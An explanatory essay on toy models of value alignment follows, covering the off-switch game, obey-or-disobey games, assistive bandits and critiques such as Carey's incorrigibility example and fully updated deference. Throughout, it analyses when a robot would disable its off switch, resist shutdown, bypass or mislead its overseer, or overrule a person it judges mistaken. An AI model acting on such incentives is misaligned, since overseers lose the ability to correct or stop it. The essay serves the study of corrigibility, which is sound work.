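# Off-switch, obedience and bandit games as tests of value alignment: what they can and cannot show

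## What are these games, and what do they take from inverse reinforcement learning?

Value alignment is the problem of making a machine pursue what the people it serves want, when nobody can write that down in full. One way to study it is with toy games. Each game is a small model of a person and a robot that isolates one incentive or one inference. "Robot" here means any artificial assistant, with or without a body. Researchers can prove things about these models because they leave out nearly everything about real people and machines, but for the same reason it takes some care to say how far the proofs apply outside the models.

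Suppose a robot tidies a desk for an owner who has not settled how she likes it. One week the papers go in a tray, and the next they go in a pile by the lamp. If the robot reads every arrangement as a firm preference, it learns the wrong lesson, because she is only trying things out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar case to show this problem. A fixed rule such as "no loose paper" would do no better if it left out something she cares about. She needs a robot that works towards whatever she would turn out to like, treats her habits and requests as evidence about that, and perhaps shows her an arrangement she would never have tried.

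The worry about fixed rules is old. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that before giving a task to a machine we cannot easily interfere with, we should make sure its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". The paper also repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

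### Reward, belief and inference

A reward is a number that scores how good an outcome is for someone. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as where everything on a desk lies. Some of what matters may be hidden from the robot, especially what its owner likes, so it uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility. Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to her wanting the papers in the tray. If putting them there is worth 10 to her when she wants it and −10 when she doesn't, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Leaving them alone is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected value moves the papers.

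The robot changes its beliefs by Bayesian updating. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the latest observation was under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. The reward is easy to specify in chess, where a win, a draw and a loss have obvious scores, but hard to specify for a task like cleaning a table. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give that difficulty as the reason for using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from observed behaviour. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

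Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer the right one, as Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than any other. Ng and Russell picked the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Other methods, including one in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), keep a probability distribution over reward functions. The toy games mostly do the same, using a Bayesian belief.

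### The noisily rational person

To learn from choices, the robot needs an assumption about how people choose. Perfect choice is a dangerous one. A single slip would drive the probability of the true hypothesis to zero, and no later evidence could revive it. The usual assumption is that the person is noisily rational: she chooses better options more often, with a chance of error that shrinks as the stakes grow. In symbols,

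P(choice) ∝ exp(value / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β is the noise level. At β = 0 she always picks the best option. As β grows, her choices approach a coin toss.

If the tray is worth 3 to her and the pile 1, then with β = 1 she chooses the tray with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. With β = 2 the probability drops to 73%, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 98%. If the two arrangements differed by only 0.2, she would pick the better one 55% of the time at β = 1.

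The same numbers determine what the robot learns. Suppose it starts undecided between two hypotheses, that she values the tray at 3 and the pile at 1, or the reverse. With β = 1, seeing her choose the tray once raises its belief in the first hypothesis from 50% to 88%, and seeing her choose it again raises that to 98%. If the robot assumed β = 2 instead, the same two choices would raise its belief only to 88%. Choices alone also cannot reveal the overall scale of her values, because doubling both the values and β leaves every probability unchanged.

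Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula to Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, under which people pick an option in proportion to its desirability. Economists derive it from models, surveyed by Rawat and Rust, in which the person maximises perfectly but her tastes include random shocks that the observer cannot see. For one particular distribution of shocks, her behaviour looks exactly noisily rational to the observer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further justifications, including one in which thinking about options takes effort, but notes that other models of noisy choice are also plausible.

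*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* multiply by β instead of dividing by it. Their β measures rationality, so a noise level of 2 is β = 0.5 in their notation.

### Bandits

So far the person has known what she likes. The multi-armed bandit is the standard model of someone who does not. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) explains that the options are called "arms" by analogy with the lever of a slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Each arm gives a random reward around an average that the player does not know, and the player can learn about an arm only by pulling it. For the owner of the desk, each arrangement is an arm and a day working with it is a pull.

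A bandit player sees only the reward from the arm she pulls. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to the treatment given, but never how the same patient would have responded to another. The player can use each pull to explore, by choosing an arm in order to learn, or to exploit, by choosing the arm that looks best so far. If she only exploits, one unlucky first pull may put her off the best arm for good.

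Regret is the reward a player loses by not choosing the best arm from the start. If the better of two arms gives an average reward of 0.8 and the other gives 0.5, a player who pulls the worse arm 10 times in 50 has a regret of 10 × 0.3 = 3.

### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot infers a person's reward function by watching her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in achieving value alignment by having the robot then maximise that reward. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot would adopt her reward function as its own. If she goes to the kitchen every morning for coffee, the robot would try to get coffee for itself, when its job is to see that she gets some. The more serious fault is that the method assumes the person acts as if she were alone, so it doesn't allow for her teaching the robot. A person making coffee as efficiently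 as possible will not stop to show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

Their alternative, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which most people now call the assistance game, gives a person and a robot the same reward function. That function depends on a parameter θ, which is drawn at random at the start and fixes what the person wants. The person sees θ but the robot does not, although both know how likely each value was. At every step they observe the state of the world and choose their actions, and each sees what the other did. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because both activities raise the shared reward.

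An example with office supplies shows the person's side of this. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and only her own items count, she does best to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

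Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a case where a person loses all influence over the outcome because a robot ignores this kind of signal. The two are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that expects her to act as if she were alone gives this move a probability of 100% if she wants the first shape and 50% if she wants the second, so the odds on the first shape only double. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, it still favours the second and will build it whatever she does. A robot that expects her to choose informative moves infers at once that she wants the first shape.

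Some assistance games are small enough to solve by hand, but larger ones are hard to solve. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated version in which the person moves first. The assistant sees the person's move and later the score, but never the preference behind the move. They give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee, which is about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

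### The three games

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single encounter. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and a robot that is off is worth 0. She chooses based on U, but the robot has only a belief about U. If she is noisily rational, she allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). The authors measure the robot's incentive to wait as the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of its other two options.

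The obey-or-disobey game in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) runs over many rounds. In each round, the person orders an action in a new situation. The robot, which has a record of all her earlier orders, either follows the new one or does something else. Its action doesn't affect the next round's situation. Each action has several features, such as the strength and temperature of a cup of coffee, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights never change, and only the person knows them. Her orders are noisily rational, so they carry information about the weights but are sometimes mistaken. Milli and colleagues measure obedience, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns for the person compared with always following orders.

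In the assistive bandit, the person does not start out knowing her own reward function. She requests an arm based on the rewards from earlier pulls, and the robot then pulls either that arm or a different one. She sees which arm was pulled and the reward it gave, but the robot never sees the reward. Chan and colleagues compare the pair's regret with the regret the person would incur alone. They also define a passive version, the inverse bandit, in which the robot pulls no arms and has to infer their values from the person's choices.

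### What a toy game can establish

The weakest claim a game can support is that something is possible. One worked example is enough to prove it, whatever is true of real people.

The office-supplies game is a counterexample to the idea that people always teach best by doing the task as well as they can. One exception is enough to disprove a claim about all cases, so the counterexample holds even though nobody makes staples two at a time.

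A stronger kind of claim is that one quantity rises with another. In the off-switch game, for example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the robot's incentive to wait for the person, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. Their plots assume that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that the person chooses in a specified way. The trend follows mathematically from these assumptions and would have to be derived again under different ones.

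Most readers will want to know whether real people and machines behave like the players in these games. In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of many messier situations, and say they expect their game's core insights to generalise. They may be right, but the theorems assume how the person chooses and so cannot show this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, which uses simple bandit strategies in place of human ones.

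Support for a claim of this last kind has to come from outside the game, and it is not always found. Bobu and colleagues asked people online to pick a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on the left and one on the right, 47.5% chose left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, both similar to the first one on that side. The noisily rational formula treats each route as a separate option, so it predicts that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, but 41% of the 37 people in that group chose left.

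## When does a robot gain by leaving its off switch working?

In a radio talk in 1951, Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That works only if the machine leaves its switch alone. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to interfere with the switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Even without a survival instinct, a robot sent for coffee has to stay on to fetch it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount that others in the field thought a machine would resist being turned off only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself.

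Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the off-switch game came partly out of this dispute. His adviser, Stuart Russell, was giving talks about the dangers of advanced AI and kept meeting researchers who did not recognise the incentive. The team wanted to demonstrate it with simple mathematics and find out what would remove it.

The person in the game acts on U, the action's worth to her, but she cannot write it down for the robot. The robot's three moves lead to these payoffs, which the two of them share:

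| Robot's move | She presses the switch | She lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |

Her choice matters only in the bottom row. The game lets the robot decide whether she has a working switch. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the team wanted to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the game had to include a move that bypasses it. "Acting at once" covers any way of doing this, from disabling the switch to keeping her away from it.

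### The waiting incentive

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead. The waiting incentive, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as Δ, is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value under the robot's belief. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's better alternative.

Waiting and acting lead to different outcomes only if she presses the switch, so waiting beats acting by −E[(1 − π(U))U], which is the expected losses she prevents minus the expected gains she blocks. Waiting and switching off lead to different outcomes only if she lets the robot go ahead, so waiting beats switching off by E[π(U)U]. The waiting incentive is the smaller of these two margins.

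Now suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. She never blocks a gain or allows a loss. Waiting therefore beats acting by

P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

which is the probability of a loss times its average size, and it beats switching off by P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Neither margin can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, both margins are above zero and waiting is the single best move. This is the game's main theorem, and it holds for a belief of any shape.

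Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its owner in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the waiting incentive is 18 − 10 = 8.

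If the range runs from −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The incentive to ask is still positive, as the theorem requires, but it has shrunk to 0.5. If the delay from asking made her worse off by 1, the assistant would do better to book without asking.

A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by leaving its off switch working. If it is sure that U equals some number u, then Δ = π(u)u − max(u, 0), which is −(1 − π(u))u when u is positive and π(u)u when u is negative. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, which would make waiting attractive whoever held the switch.) Both expressions are at most zero, and each equals zero only if the human is certain to choose correctly. So a robot that is sure its action is good is at best indifferent to its off switch, and any chance that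 she will make a mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could need an off switch, because the person may know something about the world that the robot doesn't, and may see that its plan would be a disaster.

### Waiting as a way of learning

The theorem closely resembles an older one about the value of information, which Neth states in the form the statistician I. J. Good gave it in 1967. An agent that maximises expected value never expects to do worse by learning something before it chooses, provided that getting the information doesn't itself reduce that value. The option that looks best now will still be available afterwards, and always choosing it would do as well on average as choosing it now. If some news would make another option look better, the agent can switch and expect to do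 better.

A rational person's decision is free information of this kind, because she presses the switch exactly when U is negative. A robot that learned the sign of U from her decision and then chose for itself would make the same choice, so it loses nothing by leaving the decision to her.

Neth points out that once she can make mistakes, waiting is no longer the same as learning, because a robot that waits has to accept her answer. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure about the hotel, but there is a 2% chance that her answer is the opposite of what she wants, perhaps because she misspeaks or the assistant mishears. Asking and obeying is then worth 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking straight away. Asking and then choosing freely is worth 40, but only because the assistant would book even after a "no", when it would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 to her. So a robot can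 value her answer as information and still prefer not to be bound by it. In this example, the assistant stops deferring to her once the error rate passes about 1.2%.

A robot learns nothing about U from a switch that is pressed at random. If the probability of a press is the same whatever U is, π is a constant c, and waiting is worth c × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting cannot be better than both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to lightning. A robot that expects its action to be useful has no reason to leave the switch working, however uncertain it is about U.

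They use this to explain an earlier, less hopeful result. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to modify a machine's goal so that it would let people shut it down but otherwise behave as before. At best, Soares's group could make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Their model did not include a person whose decision depended on whether the machine was about to do something bad. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the two models are very similar but make different assumptions about what the machine believes, and that which one applies to future systems depends on what those systems can still learn about their goals.

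Russell makes the more general point in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that when a machine can learn nothing more about its reward, it behaves the same whether it is uncertain about the reward or just uses the average reward. The random switch is an example, since the calculation depends only on E[U]. He suggests this may be why AI researchers paid so little attention to uncertainty about rewards, despite spending more than twenty years on uncertainty about the world.

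### When the person makes mistakes

How many mistakes can she make before the robot should stop waiting for her? Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p, which is above one half, and −10 otherwise. Whichever it is, she makes the wrong choice with probability q. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Waiting is worth

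10p(1 − q) − 10(1 − p)q = 10p − 10q.

Because p is above one half, acting is better than switching off, so the waiting incentive is the expected payoff from waiting minus that from acting, 10(1 − p − q). The robot waits exactly when q is below 1 − p, the chance that its own best guess is wrong. It therefore waits when it expects her to be wrong less often than it would be.

| | Acting | Waiting, q = 0 | Waiting, q = 0.1 | Waiting, q = 0.3 | Robot waits if q is below |
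|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| p = 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5% |

If she errs 10% of the time in both cases, the unsure robot gains 3 by waiting for her, while the confident robot loses 0.5. For a noisily rational person facing stakes of 10, the two cut-offs correspond to noise levels of about 25 and 3.4.

The cut-off equals 1 − p only because the possible gain and loss are the same size. In general, let G be the probability of a gain times its average size, and let L be the probability of a loss times its average size. A robot that would otherwise act waits when q is below L/(G + L). For the hotel assistant with a range of −40 to 60, this cut-off is 8/26, or 31%. With a range of −10 to 90, it is 0.5/41, or the 1.2% above. The assistant with the second range is less sure that acting will bring a gain than the robot with p = 0.95, yet it tolerates fewer mistakes,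 because the average loss from a booking she dislikes is only 5, while the average gain from one she likes is 45.

People may also block good actions more often than they allow bad ones, or the reverse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) includes this possibility in its altered version of the game. As before, waiting is better for the robot than acting if the losses its owner prevents are larger than the gains she blocks. The robot may therefore do worse by waiting for a nervous owner who stops every bad action if she also stops many good ones.

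### A normally distributed belief

A fixed error rate does not depend on the stakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a noisily rational person, with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). They assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The derivation uses a property of the normal distribution. For a smooth function f that does not grow too fast,

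E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)],

where f′ is the slope of f. This follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the bell curve at any point u is its height there times −(u − μ)/σ². Putting π in place of f gives the value of waiting:

E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′].

If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), in which 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. That leaves σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], in which E[π] is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. Either way, the probability is that of a correction, meaning that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. So in both cases

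Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction).

If her corrections were as unrelated to U as lightning strikes, the expected loss from them would be |μ| Pr(correction), because each one replaces the robot's best guess with an option it expects to be worse by |μ|.

The term σ²E[π′] is the gain that comes from her corrections depending on U. The slope π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when its value to her rises a little. If she were no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, E[π′] would be zero or less and the robot would never gain by waiting. The factor σ² is larger when the robot is less certain about U and so has more to learn from her decision. If μ is exactly zero, corrections lose nothing on average, and the robot waits for any noisily rational person, however noisy.

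The paper illustrates the case against waiting with a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so μ is well above zero and σ is small. The toddler could not tell whether something was wrong with the car's driving, so β is large, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. With μ = 10, σ = 2 and β = 20, the toddler would stop the car about 38% of the time, almost regardless of how well it was driving. The waiting incentive is about 0.05 − 3.78 = −3.73, so the car should keep driving and not offer the switch.

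The result also depends on how sure the car is that the trip is a good one. With μ = 2 and σ = 10, the car is very unsure, and the same toddler gives it a waiting incentive of about 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so it does slightly better by waiting for the toddler's decision than by acting on its own guess. If the passenger is instead an adult with a noise level of 1, the incentive rises to 3.85 − 0.84 = 3.01.

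Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the toddler's problem is limited reasoning, and that the argument clearly doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But it can briefly apply to a competent driver. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that someone who has to turn their attention back to the road and work out how to drive may do worse than the car's best guess.

### What extra uncertainty costs

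A designer could strengthen a robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. For example, if the person is rational and the robot's belief is normally distributed with a mean of 10, doubling the standard deviation from 5 to 10 raises the incentive to wait from 0.04 to 0.83.

But the robot computes that incentive from its own belief, while its owner's payoff depends on the true probability that the action is good. Suppose that probability is 95% and the owner errs 10% of the time. If the designer makes the robot believe that p is only 0.6, it computes an incentive of 3 and waits. On average it then earns her 8.5, when acting at once would have earned her 9.

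Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a fuller version of this problem, in which a designer programs a robot for a customer they have never met. The designer knows from market research how U varies across customers, and expects each customer to give the robot a noisy indication of her own U. The designer can make the robot more uncertain about U by having it treat this indication as noisier than it is. The robot delivers the most value on average when it is as uncertain as correct Bayesian updating would leave it. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but lowers the average value it delivers.

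For the same minimum incentive to wait, the customer loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from. Suppose exactly one way of arranging a desk suits her and is worth 10 to her, while every other way is worth −1. She gives the robot a hint that is right 80% of the time. A robot that follows the hint and asks before moving anything earns 8 on average, since she turns down the wrong proposals. A robot that treats the hint as noise proposes an arrangement at random. It earns 5 on average with two possible arrangements and 1 with ten, because in this game she can refuse a bad proposal but cannot tell the robot what it should have proposed.

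"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that it may be harder to create incentives for human oversight as the decisions an AI makes become more complex. It advises designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This is demanding because the designer must supply an accurate belief about what people want, and the game is motivated by the difficulty of writing that down.

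### The limits its authors state

The game deliberately assumes that the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch, and that there is only one person, who knows exactly what the robot is proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave relaxing these assumptions, and giving the robot more options, to future work. Some small changes of this sort reverse the theorem. The researchers also describe noisy rationality as a very simple kind of error, and say that how people really make decisions is complex and hard to model.

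The game also ends after one decision. In a longer interaction, the robot would learn from each answer and have less reason to wait as it became less uncertain. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether a robot that had learned everything it could from someone's behaviour would end up like the machine that Soares and colleagues described. Hadfield-Menell said not necessarily, if the person's preferences can drift. He added that the robot would not need an off switch if it had made its inferences correctly and had no uncertainty left. Nobody outside the robot could easily check that, and he thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational agents in the limit.

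In the same interview he called assistance games an analytical tool, not a direct recipe for building a safe system. He did not think that designing a system as the solution to an assistance game would by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the Bayesian inference methods available in 2021 could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in a system powerful enough to be a threat.

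The theorem depends most heavily on the assumption that, during the game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's one decision about the switch. A robot that could learn about U in another way would have less reason to wait for her decision. In the worked example, if reading her messages raised p from 0.6 to 0.95, the robot would stop deferring to her at an error rate of 5% instead of 40%.

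A robot might also tamper with its source of information, the human, for example by misleading her about its plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this to future work. They expect that a robot that values her decision as information will have no incentive to mislead her about her own preferences. Russell argues similarly that a robot can only make itself worse off by masking the signal it learns from. The off-switch game cannot test either claim, because its robot has no move that changes what the human knows or wants.

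## Which small changes to the off-switch game reverse its result?

A robot gains by waiting for a rational person to decide, because waiting yields the larger of 0 and U, the action's value to her. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting, which yields U, or switching itself off, which yields 0.

The result holds only if the human chooses by the sign of U, the robot allows that its action might be bad, and the robot has only three moves. Critics of the game have changed these conditions one at a time.

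### When her mistakes are lopsided

Wängberg and colleagues dropped the assumptions that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that the person is noisily rational. They used the Harsanyi transformation, a standard device from game theory that replaces a player's ignorance with a random draw the player cannot see. One draw sets U, and another sets whether the person wants what is good for her or the opposite. The model therefore treats a person who errs 10% of the time as someone who always acts on what she wants, but who wants the worse outcome 10% of the time.

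The robot's choice then depends only on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and her chance of deciding correctly in each case. As before, the robot compares the losses she prevents with the gains she blocks.

The hotel assistant is 90% sure its owner would like the booking, with an average gain of 45 if she does and an average loss of 5 if she doesn't. If she blocks every bad booking but also one good booking in ten, she prevents expected losses of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and blocks expected gains of 0.9 × 0.1 × 45 = 4.05. The incentive to wait for her is then −3.55, so the assistant bypasses her. If another owner never blocks a good booking but lets half the bad ones through, she prevents expected losses of 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25 and blocks no gains. The incentive is then +0.25, so the assistant waits for her even though she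 catches fewer bad bookings.

The original theorem is the special case here in which the person makes no mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who minimises her own utility is counterintuitive, and that the robot never learns her preferences. The first objection matters little because, with only two options, choosing wrongly and choosing to make things worse are the same choice, with the same payoffs. The second is fair, since this robot starts with a fixed belief and gets no evidence before it moves.

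### When the robot would rather not hear her answer

Under Good's theorem, an agent never expects free information to make it do worse if it maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that future AI systems will meet either condition.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version of risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability. An action worth 10 with probability 95% and −10 otherwise then scores −10 + 0.95² × 20 = 8.05.

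Suppose the robot could first ask the person, who is wrong 10% of the time, and then choose freely. After a "no" it would be only 68% sure that the action was good. Acting would then score about −0.8, so it would switch itself off. Before asking, it would score the plan of asking and then choosing at −10 + 0.995² × 10 + 0.855² × 10, or about 7.2. By its own standard, the robot does better if it acts before she can speak. A robot that maximised expected value would expect 9 whether or not it asked, because it would act whatever she said.

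Neth explains that agents of this kind give special weight to the risk of misleading evidence. Agents that use ranges of probabilities and dislike ambiguity can avoid information too.

Correct updating is also hard to guarantee. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, and for some continuous quantities no program can do it. Neth argues that if the robot has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

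One answer is to avoid building robots with unusual decision theories. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk themselves and may want their machines to be too. The short proof suggests a better answer. If the person never errs, waiting gives the larger of U and 0 in every case, and under any sensible decision theory the robot should choose an option that is sometimes better and never worse. A robot that has to accept her answer also doesn't need to update on it. So these problems don't reverse the result unless her answers can mislead the robot or it is free to ignore them.

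The human's answers can mislead the robot, and Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will stop deferring. The robot might mishear her, or she might lie, answer strategically or deceive herself. A robot programmed to ignore these possibilities would have a poor model of people, and Neth doubts that anyone would deploy it for important work.

Neth accepts that a confident robot should perhaps overrule a person who is probably mistaken, provided the robot's initial belief is reasonable. A reasonable initial belief is presumably as hard to write down as the reward function itself. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. If the robot is confident enough, and doubts that it would hear people correctly, it goes ahead without asking.

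### When the robot has the wrong reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game with a single sign error. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) The person's taste, θ, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She knows θ and gives the robot orders. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

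The robot has the right formula in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, it has a plus where the minus should be, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. With the wrong formula, the robot is still uncertain about θ and learns about it from her orders, but nothing she says can make it rate the safe action above the risky one.

The error does harm when θ is 1. This happens in 5% of cases, and she loses 50 each time, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases earn her at most 2 each, which raises the average by at most 1.9, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does. Giving the robot a shutdown action doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 otherwise, so it ignores her instruction.

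The theorem does not apply because the robot calculates its incentive to wait from its own belief, and although it is uncertain about other things, it assigns no probability to the risky action being bad.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Forced obedience.** Engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction. She can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a route to the risky outcome that avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it.
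- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the working one, and she gets nothing from either.
- **Compensation.** The robot receives as much for shutting down as it expected to earn by continuing. Its choice then depends on trifles. If avoiding the switch costs it slightly, it leaves the switch alone. If it can gain slightly, say by reusing the switch's parts, it avoids the switch.

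Designing the robot's belief to allow for the formula itself being wrong may not solve the problem. Carey argues that Bayesian reasoning over every possible reward function is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors. Milli and colleagues found a related problem in the obey-or-disobey game, where the robot's model can leave out a feature that matters to the person.

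Carey would prefer safety to depend on one small module that engineers can check. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops a similar idea. It proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for accepting correction in every environment where it can shut down, tamper with its reward or cause a catastrophe. The paper instead proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. A wrong sign in the task reward would then not affect the off switch, but a wrong sign in the safety reward still would.

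### When the robot can learn without stopping

The objection from completed learning adds a fourth move to the robot's options. This objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* is the standard statement of it.

A robot starts with three equally likely theories of what people want. It begins to act on one of them, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that this theory is wrong. It now considers the other two equally likely. Acting on the right theory is worth 100, acting on a wrong one is worth 0, and a compromise between the two remaining theories is worth 40. If the robot shuts down, people will pursue what they want without it and achieve an outcome worth 60. Shutting down looks best, since picking one of the remaining theories at random is worth only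 50 on average.

But the robot could also keep people from the switch, study them until it knows which theory is right, and then act on it. That is worth close to 100. Unlike in the original game, the robot can get plenty of evidence besides her decision. The value of information, which was its reason to wait, is now a reason to stay on. If delay does no harm, learning first cannot be worse than shutting down now, because the robot can still shut down later if it learns too little. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist before it has learned anything.

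According to Arbital, if designers made the robot believe that watching people would teach it nothing, they would also remove its reason to shut down. The robot shuts down because it expects people to act well by the standards of the right theory. If what people do depends on which theory is right, the robot can learn the theory by watching them.

If one of the robot's theories is true, its refusal benefits people by the game's own measure, because they get 100 instead of 60. The refusal is dangerous when none of the theories is true. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The robot has some reason to listen to people while it is uncertain about the colour, but none after they tell it "red". As in Carey's game, the robot isn't uncertain about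 the thing it has got wrong.

Russell replied to the article that a method for learning human values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also maintained that the robot would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that if the rule learns the wrong values, it does nothing to make the robot accept shutdown. He added that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that did what people wanted but that they could not shut down.

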